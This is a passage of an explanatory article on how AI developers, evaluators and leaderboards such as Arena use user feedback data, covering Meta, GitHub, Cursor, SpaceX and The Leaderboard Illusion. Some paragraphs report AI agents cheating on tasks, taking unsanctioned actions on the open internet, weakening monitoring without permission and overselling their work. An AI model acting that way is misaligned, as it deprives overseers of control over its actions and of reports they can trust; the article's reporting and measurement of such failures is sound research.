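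The farewells of Meta's assistant show why the records are more useful together. An analyst with only the log could have seen that farewells attracted extra hearts, which looks like a harmless fact about how conversations end. Someone with only the weights could have seen that the new version said goodbye too often, but would have had to guess why. Meta had both, and could also check the classifier that connected them.

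Hindsight self-distillation, which trains a model on what users write after its answers, gives a more technical example. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. The usual correction for such a mismatch gives each logged answer a weight:

w = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and μ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives it.

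Suppose GPT-4 gives a short answer to some question 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, and Qwen does the reverse. A log of 100 answers from GPT-4 would contain about 80 short ones and 20 long ones. Each short answer gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each long one gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted log then counts as 20 short answers and 80 long ones, which matches Qwen's behaviour.

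Calculating these weights requires μ, but WildChat contains the text of the answers and not their probabilities. The researchers therefore averaged over the logged answers without weighting them, which they acknowledge is biased. In the example, most of the training would be on short answers that Qwen seldom writes, so Qwen might learn little about the faults in its own long ones.

A company that serves its own model can easily avoid this problem, because its software already calculates the probabilities as it writes each answer and only has to save them. But GPT-4's probabilities would have helped the researchers less than the example suggests, because the weight for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token in a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the new model, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a handful of such answers would outweigh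 the rest of the log. If each token is only 0.5% more likely, as might happen when the new model is a slightly updated version of the old one, the weight is about 2.7. So the correction works best for a company whose logged answers came from a recent version of the model it is training.

Only a matching experiment on fresh answers from the same models could show how much larger the researchers' gains would have been without this bias.

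### Meta's advertising model

Meta has also trained a model on reactions from people who never used it. Its Text Generation feature rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways, and the advertiser chooses which versions to run. People on Facebook then click the ad or scroll past it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used such clicks to train the model, AdLlama.

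The training data came from ads that people had written. Many advertisers were already testing several texts for the same ad with the same image, title and target audience. For each pair of texts, the team marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as better. These pairs have the same form as annotators' comparisons, so the team could train a reward model with the formula OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

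The team also tried to predict each text's click-through rate directly instead of comparing pairs, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because the image and the audience affect clicks at least as much as the wording does. Comparing two texts for the same ad removes most of that influence, though perhaps not all, since Meta's delivery system shows versions that do well more often and could show the two texts to somewhat different people.

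A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters then learned, through reinforcement learning, to write ads that the reward model scored highly. The reward included the usual penalty for drifting from the original model and another for length, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

In a ten-week A/B test from February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to a model that had only learned to imitate example ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the effect could be much smaller. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8), so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving the delivery system more texts to choose from, and not from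 better writing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the clicks either, because the imitation model had no reinforcement learning. A model trained on annotators' opinions of ads might have beaten it too. Jiang and colleagues also treat clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The results concern what advertisers gained and don't show whether the people who clicked were glad they had.

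Hardly anyone but Meta could have built this training set. Advertisers can see the results of their own ads, but most have too few views to learn much about wording. By the formula for A/B tests, it takes about 120,000 views of each text to reliably tell a click-through rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%. Meta can pool weak evidence from many advertisers. A rival with an equally good language model could write the ads but wouldn't know which ones people had clicked on.

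### What users agree to

Contracts and privacy settings limit what even an integrated developer can do with its log. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train models on how people use Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. Until then, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings*, GitHub had stated that it would not train on data from any plan.

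The data can include users' prompts, the suggestions they accepted or changed, their votes, the code around the cursor, file names and how they moved around a project. GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored code. But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the parts Copilot reads to answer count as interaction data, and GitHub may train on them. Those parts can include code someone else wrote.

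According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub may share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft, its parent company, which may use it to develop their own AI. Affiliates must also honor a user's decision to opt out. GitHub won't give the data to outside model providers for their own training. If a user gives a thumbs-down to an answer from an outside company's model, Microsoft can therefore receive the vote for AI development, but the company that built the model can't.

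For users in the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent. Users can object to the processing.

Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could train on chats from personal accounts unless the user changed a setting, but promised not to train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic had generally left consumers' chats out of training for years before it adopted this approach in August 2025. OpenAI's terms also allowed it to train on the whole conversation if a user who had opted out gave one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

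Individual users get little in return for leaving the training setting on. People who opt out of GitHub's programme keep all of Copilot's features, and they benefit as much as anyone else if the models improve. GitHub also trains by default on data from individuals who pay for Pro plans, but an employer's business plan excludes all its staff's data without anyone having to change a setting. Because individuals have so little reason to volunteer, the amount of data a company collects probably depends heavily on the default.

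Opting out later has a limited effect. GitHub stops collecting data when a user opts out, and users can ask it to delete what it already has. But deleting a record doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

### Who is missing from the training data

These terms exclude some kinds of work almost completely. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows Copilot to be used with the university's code only under business or enterprise licences that the university manages. Staff may not use a personal plan with that code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval. If other large employers have similar rules, GitHub will get plenty of data from hobby projects and freelance work, but little from the old, sprawling software that companies maintain.

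Weighting can correct for groups that vote too often, but not for a group that contributes no data. Suppose half of a coding agent's users have business plans that exclude their data from training, and the agent satisfies 60% of business users and 80% of individual users. Overall satisfaction is 70%, but the developer would estimate 80% from the data it can train on, however it weights that data. A separate survey of business users could reveal the gap, but it wouldn't provide the training examples needed to close it.

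GitHub has partly filled the gap with data from Microsoft's own employees. It reports, without giving figures, that models trained on these data improved and that users accepted more of their suggestions in several programming languages. Microsoft's engineers work on large company projects, but they all share one company's tools and habits, so they can't represent a bank or a hospital very well.

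Cursor doesn't train on a user's data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and "editor actions" and train its models on them, according to the clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*. More than 50% of users have Privacy Mode on, according to Cursor's security page as quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. If that is still true, Composer learns from the reactions of fewer than half of Cursor's users, and those users may well have less sensitive code than the rest.

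Cursor is unlikely to run short of data, since even a small part of its traffic produces billions of tokens. The danger is that training will make Composer better at the work Cursor can collect data from, while the company has no direct way to train on failures that occur mostly in confidential projects.

### How Cursor went from buying models to training them

Cursor was first built on other companies' models, and OpenAI supplied it for nearly four years. By September 2025, Cursor was also training its own model for Cursor Tab. Tab was a natural place to start because it needs a small, fast model and produces a great many accepted and rejected suggestions.

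Training a full coding agent became more urgent for Cursor when its suppliers became its main competitors. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, overtook Cursor's in late 2025, and that Cursor then declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority. As long as Cursor depended on Anthropic and OpenAI, it had to pay them for the models behind its product while they sold similar products directly to programmers.

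Cursor had the reactions of many programmers but lacked the computing power to make full use of them. SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, owned a very large supercomputer called Colossus but lacked comparable data from programmers. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) describes the agreement that SpaceX and Cursor announced in April as part of SpaceX's effort to catch up in AI coding tools. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) explains that the collaboration would pair Cursor's expertise with Colossus. According to Sacra, it also gave xAI access to Cursor's large collection of developers' edits.

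In July, the two companies released Grok 4.5, which they had built together, to all Cursor users. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor said it made the deal to gain access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run models, and Cursor expected to use them to build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

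The purchase also raised the question of who could use Cursor's log. In its Slack directory entry, Cursor promises never to use customers' data "for third-party training". Before the purchase, xAI was a third party. Afterwards it belonged to the same group as Cursor, much as Microsoft and GitHub belong to one group, and the promise's wording leaves unclear whether the Grok team still counts as a third party. Users' own settings still matter. In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, yu-iskw asked which rules applied to Grok Bot, another of the group's products, and was told that anyone using it through a Cursor account keeps their Cursor privacy settings.

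Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed to cut off access on 12 November and to withhold Astra, its next model. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to IDC (2026), xAI did so by using OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so the stated reasons may not be the only ones.

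Training one company's model on the outputs of another's is a form of distillation, and it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. IDC, a market research firm, points out that Cursor can generate a large stream of OpenAI's outputs on tasks such as debugging and code review, and notes that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing them. Cursor's log would be unusually valuable for distillation because it can show which outputs programmers kept and which they deleted. A rival that bought OpenAI's outputs through the ordinary interface would need its own way to separate the good ones from the bad.

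However, OpenAI's leverage was limited. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. Cursor could then presumably still have recorded what they did with the answers, if their settings allowed it.

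OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting off access. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. The deal makes the GPT-6 family, including Astra, available in Grok Build (*OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI says the deal includes stronger protections around how others can use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made it possible (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026).

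SpaceX develops its own models and now also offers a competitor's in its coding product, Grok Build. It can therefore see how programmers react to Grok, Composer and GPT-6 on the same kinds of work, a comparison that OpenAI can't make from its own products. SpaceX can use those reactions to learn where its own models fall behind. Its contract with OpenAI determines how far it can go in training on GPT-6's answers.

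## What evaluators without a product can and cannot measure

Evaluators without a product include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, and academics who audit a model through the same interface as any paying customer. They can also compare several companies' models, but without a product like SpaceX's they have to set the tasks and judge the results themselves.

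### What controlled tests do well

An evaluator who sets a task can decide in advance what counts as doing it properly, which helps most when a model's work looks better than it is. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating when it tested models that companies had shared with it. A customer who only checked whether the program ran might have been happy with some of them.

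Evaluators can also test for behaviour that would rarely appear in ordinary chat logs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a cybersecurity challenge at the UK institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and the institute had not expected anything so severe. A developer who relied on customer reports would learn of such behaviour only after it had affected somebody.

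If an evaluator keeps its questions secret, developers can't train on them. The secrecy is weaker when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send every question there. The evaluator needs either a promise that the developer won't keep the questions or a copy of the weights so it can run the model itself.

Evaluators also have no customers to please, so an outside body that had found OpenAI's GPT-4o update too flattering would have had no commercial reason to play down the result. It may still feel pressure to do so, because developers usually choose who can test their models before release.

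### What the evaluator cannot see

A controlled test measures how often a model fails at a given task. How often it fails in use also depends on how common each task is:

overall failure rate = sum over all tasks of (share of use × failure rate on that task)

Suppose an assistant misreads 10% of long contracts and makes a mistake in 1% of everyday emails. If contracts are 5% of its work and emails are the rest, it fails 1.45% of the time, but if contracts are 40%, it fails 4.6% of the time. A test can measure both error rates, but only the company that runs the product knows how much of the work is contracts.

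The evaluator also doesn't know which users encounter the failures. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, one model behaved badly towards only 2% of users, and published tests didn't detect it. An evaluator could add users' background details to its questions, but it would have to guess which details matter.

The harm also depends on what users do next. If an assistant invents a court case, a lawyer who looks it up loses a few minutes, but one who doesn't may cite it to a judge. An evaluator who counts invented cases can't tell how often either happens.

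An outside evaluator can test an update by putting the same questions to the old and new versions, as long as both are available. But it can't randomly assign a product's users to the two versions, so it can't measure whether their conversations went better or worse. It may also have very little time. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days.

### Substitutes for a product's log

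Public logs contain real requests, but mostly to old models. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, partly because the models in the logs were poor at using feedback and no logs of newer models were available. Evaluators can put the old prompts to a new model, as Potts and Sudhof did, but no user reacts to the new answers.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used newer logs, the SWE-chat sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, to estimate how often agents misbehave in practice. In 1.9% of sessions, the agent severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8%, it severely oversold its work, making it look better than it was. A controlled test can't measure these rates. But each model's results came from a different, non-random subset of the data, so the study can't reliably rank the models. Open-source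 developers may also supervise agents differently from a bank's programmers.

Simulated users are cheap and can react to any model, but their feedback tends to be too helpful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repaired 78% of answers when another model had planted the error and written the correction, and 53% when a real user had complained. The two sets also contained different questions, and the automatic check was unreliable on real complaints, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. AI judges, which could replace users' votes, often miss the corrections that users ask for.

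An evaluator can pay a panel of real people, assign them to models at random, test current models and question those who would normally give no feedback. ThoughtTrace relied on recruited participants, as did Naveed and Fain's study of frank and flattering assistants. Such participants have less at stake than someone who needs the answer, and they usually leave before finding out whether it worked.

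Panels are also too small to measure rare harms. Anthropic found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations on Claude.ai. At that rate, there would be a 46% chance that 1,000 panel conversations included no cases. Panels would probably also lack the people most at risk, since an evaluator could hardly justify recruiting people in a crisis to see whether a chatbot makes it worse.

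### Access that a developer grants

Some research is possible only with a developer's cooperation, such as the Claude.ai study by Sharma and colleagues. Two of its four authors worked outside Anthropic, at the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. The team used a tool that summarises groups of conversations, and published rates and summaries but no raw chats, so another group would need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat the analysis.

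Even with access, the team couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next, because privacy restrictions limited it to single conversations. It also couldn't establish whether a model update had changed anything. In the conversations that users had rated, distortion potential became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to these models, because the people who gave ratings may also have changed.

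More often, outsiders receive individual cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. Two more incidents came anonymously from companies that took part in an assessment in February and March 2026. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more incidents than other developers. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list without knowing how many sessions had no incident.

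European law gives outsiders some rights to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, but it applies to a chat assistant only if the European Commission has designated the assistant as one of these services. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain a copy of their own data, which they could donate to an evaluator. That would produce another log from volunteers, though it would cover current models.

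### Evaluating by running a product

Public voting sites blur the usual division between evaluators and companies with products, because they run a product in order to evaluate models. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. When it launched a commercial service in September 2025, LMArena reported over 3 million monthly users and 2 million monthly votes.

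The site avoids several of the problems above. Its visitors are real people who ask their own questions and react to current models, including some that developers haven't released. They also compare rival companies' models under the same conditions, which a developer can't arrange in a product that offers only its own models.

But many visitors come to try out models, and they vote before they can know whether an answer worked. In 2025 the site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

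Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that also links a reward model's scores to annotators' choices. On Arena's scale, a model that leads a rival by 100 points should win about 64% of the decisive votes between them, and a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of favouring a few large companies. They combined data on two million of the site's comparisons (called "battles") and audited 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

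The researchers disclose that they had a stake in the outcome. Most worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the project grew out of Cohere's complaint that the site was showing one of the company's models too rarely. The others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the site.

Their most serious charge is that a company could privately test several anonymous variants of an unreleased model, see their scores and publish only the best. The team counted 27 variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. It found ten from Google in the first three months of the year and none from academic laboratories.

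Publishing only the best score helps a company even if all its variants are equally good. As a test, the team secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a company can exploit that noise by entering many copies. These two had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. With that margin, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high.

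More votes reduce this error. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it disappears as new votes arrive. But by then the developer may already have announced its rank. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that gave much larger gains. The paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and since the spread determines the gain, the simulation can't show how much Meta benefited.

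Much of the simulated gain was not luck, because the simulated variants also differed in real quality. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model, which is reasonable if votes measure what users need. But the favourite among 27 variants may have won partly because of its cheerful tone or layout, and new votes from the same kind of visitor would not remove that advantage.

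The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Arena published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it says any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

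### Who received the data

A company whose models appear more often on the site receives more of its visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The table adds the other groups. A model is fully open-source if its developer publishes other material, such as training code, along with the weights. The proprietary row is based on the assumption that all the remaining models were proprietary.

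| | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model therefore received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one, a much smaller gap than the comparison between OpenAI and 83 models suggests. But a company can pool the prompts sent to all its models, so company totals matter more for training.

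Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that open models made up 40.9% if open-weight models such as Llama were included. In the paper, open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

The site's choices accounted for part of the gap. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

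Developers who serve their own models see every prompt the site sends them. Those whose models run on another company's servers had to rely on public data or request a sample of up to 20%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

### Does training on Arena data raise scores?

To estimate the value of the data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, with the same number of training steps but different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

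| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the paper reports a relative gain of 112%), which is far more than chance could explain with 500 prompts. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site.

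Singh and colleagues used ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from Arena's human votes. But as with Meta's heart classifier, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena's data. Some of the gain could come from a style that GPT-4o scores higher than Arena's visitors would.

The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help a model on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show whether the model also became more useful elsewhere. The researchers conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. MMLU is a poor test of this, because a model can become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning new facts. Real requests from a different product would have been more informative.

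### What Arena has changed

Arena promised clearer rules in its reply. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of the rules in force since April 2026, adopts some of the paper's five recommendations.

| Recommendation in the paper | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Not adopted. The developer receives the results privately and can withdraw a variant |
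| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models with uncertain scores more often | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It originally promised to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that shows an unreleased model to the public on Arena under its own name must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, but they don't stop a developer from entering 27 variants and releasing the one that visitors like best.

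According to the policy, Arena also weights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. Weighting can make the ranking fairer, but it doesn't change who receives the prompts. In 2025, LMArena gave developers samples of up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models. In the 2026 policy, Arena promises them conversation data "to help them improve their models" and mentions no upper limit.

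### Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard

Arena now earns its money from the kind of companies it ranks. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, gives developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how visitors react to their models. According to The Next Web, annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, though customers pay by usage and could stop at any time. Yupp, the only other start-up with a similar voting site, closed in March.

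*LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a press release from January 2026, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to improve their models. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as the companies that sell human ratings for training. A developer with few users of its own can buy reactions from people who have tried its model. But as more developers tune their models to please Arena's visitors, a high rank becomes weaker evidence that a model is good at anything other than pleasing them.

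When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests. It has a strong reason to keep this promise, since a ranking that customers could buy would soon be worth little. It also publishes the code that calculates the scores, along with a fraction of its data. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation, but they can't check every decision about which models to show or which private results to withhold. Singh and colleagues had to collect battles from the site themselves to count the anonymous variants, and they had some of their other data because Cohere was a participant.

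In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Arena argued that fixed benchmarks fail once models detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in actual use. Arena offered to fill that role and published a ranking of how well models are aligned with what people want. The ranking measures whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task.

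OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. OpenAI is also one of the companies that use Arena's evaluations, which gives outsiders a good reason to want the underlying conversations, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. A visitor who believes a model's false claim that it has finished a task may well vote for that model, so votes alone can't detect this kind of failure and someone has to check the work.

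## Whether more feedback gives a lasting advantage

Arena sells developers data on users' reactions, and SpaceX bought a company that had such data. Both deals are worth more to the buyer if a company with more feedback than its rivals tends to stay ahead.

*Echo* (2026), which presents a method for training an agent on the way users refine its work, predicts that more feedback will give a lasting advantage. As models converge in basic ability, the paper argues, a widely used product exposes its maker to unusual requests and private business rules that appear nowhere on the internet. A model that handles these well attracts more professional users, who supply more such requests and rules, and this cycle becomes "the primary barrier to entry for competitors". In *RL in Real Life*, published by the venture capital firm Greylock, partner Shreya Shekhar calls a product that learns continuously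 from its users the biggest "self-reinforcing product moat", although she concedes that "the jury is still out". Many executives have long believed something similar about customer data in general, but the economist Andrei Hagiu, quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, says that "this thinking is usually wrong".

The argument has five premises:

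1. A company with more users gets more usable feedback.
2. Feedback improves the product.
3. The improvement does not level off early.
4. Rivals cannot obtain an equivalent.
5. A better product draws more users.

If all five conditions hold, a company's lead helps it get further ahead. If any of them fails, the company may still be ahead, but it has to stay ahead by other means.

### From more users to a better product

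A company with ten times as many users will probably collect about ten times as many reactions, but it may not be able to use them all. Business contracts often keep customers' data out of training, so a company that grows by selling to large employers can gain a lot of revenue but very little training data. More votes also don't correct a bias in who votes or what voters reward.

On the other hand, feedback from a wider variety of users is useful even when the amount stays the same. Peng and colleagues got better reward models from the same number of examples when ten times as many users had supplied them. A large product also allows more precise A/B tests, since a company with ten times the traffic can detect changes about a third as large. It can then keep small improvements that a smaller rival couldn't tell from noise, even if it never trains on user feedback.

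Feedback has improved products on the measures that companies report, but usually in small steps, such as the 2.28% rise in edits that Cursor's users kept. OpenAI had an enormous supply of votes from ChatGPT users and still released an update that it had to withdraw within days. Small gains could still produce a large lead if they kept adding up, so whether the advantage lasts depends largely on how fast the returns diminish.

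### A model of diminishing returns

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) sets out the usual assumption, which is that more data always improves a system but eventually helps less and less. Statistics supplies a simple version, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose that a model trained on n reactions makes mistakes at a rate of

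error = 1 / √n

and that the market leader always has ten times as many reactions as its closest follower. If n is the follower's number, the gap between them is

gap = 1/√n − 1/√(10n) ≈ 0.68 / √n

| Reactions (follower and leader) | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 100,000 | 1% | 0.32% | 0.68 points |
| 1 million and 10 million | 0.1% | 0.032% | 0.068 points |
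| 1 million and 10 million, spread evenly over 10,000 types of task | 10% | 3.2% | 6.8 points |

When both companies grow a hundredfold, the gap shrinks tenfold. A user who asks ten questions a day would at first get one extra mistake from the follower about every two weeks, and after the growth about every five months. But if the same reactions are split over 10,000 types of task, the follower has only 100 for each. The gap for each type is then a hundred times as large as the overall gap after the growth, and the user gets an extra mistake about every day and a half.

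The gap shrinks because of the square root and because the gap is measured by subtraction. The leader always makes about a third as many mistakes as the follower, and a hospital might care more about that ratio than about the difference. If quality instead rises with the logarithm of the number of reactions, a tenfold lead produces the same gap at every scale, because log(10n) − log(n) is always log 10.

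The hundredfold larger gap comes from assuming that a model learns nothing about other tasks from reactions to one type of task. That would be true of 10,000 separate averages, but a language model that has learned from complaints to keep to a word limit in summaries will probably do so in letters too. If every lesson carried over perfectly, the gap would return to 0.068 points. The gap for real products must be somewhere in between. Their traffic is also uneven, so both companies have plenty of reactions to common tasks and the leader's advantage is mostly in rare ones.

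Both results assume that enough reactions would bring the error down to zero. If users consistently reward certain mistakes, part of the error remains however many people react. Suppose this fixed part is 2 points for the leader, so its total error with ten million votes is 2.03%. A follower with a fixed part of 0.5 points and just 10,000 ratings from careful experts would have a total error of 1.5%, making its model better than the leader's.

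Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as coding agents take on longer tasks. If Cursor gets one verdict on the same amount of work that used to bring 30, the noise in each verdict has to be about 5.5 times smaller (the square root of 30) for the model to learn as much as before. A verdict on finished work may well be that much clearer, but if it isn't, small companies will suffer most, since even Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would split the data further. That would favour whichever company already serves the organisation, which may not be the one with the most users overall.

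Feedback also loses value over time. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) estimates that after seven to eight years, text has lost about half its value for predicting the next word. User feedback probably loses value much faster, because it concerns the mistakes of one model. An early start therefore matters less than having many users now.

### What search engines gain from user data

Economists have measured these curves for search engines, which have learned from clicks for much longer than assistants have learned from votes. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz repeatedly answered a sample of 5,000 queries with the same algorithm, varying the share of its past click records that the algorithm used from 0.1% to 100%. Two research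 assistants and 563 crowdworkers then rated results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine produced them.

| Queries, by popularity | Average searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
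| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular queries but much worse for rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic. This resembles the model with many separate tasks, in which a small company can have plenty of data overall but too little about most of what people ask.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect for rare queries, though. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks on each link and rounded down, so a link with one click was left with none. A search engine that really had half the data would still have a click on about half of those links. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, partly because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller dataset. It is hard to tell which bias is larger.

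Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, followed new queries in the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and measured how often users clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. Going from 1 search to 5,000 added 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling. They calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

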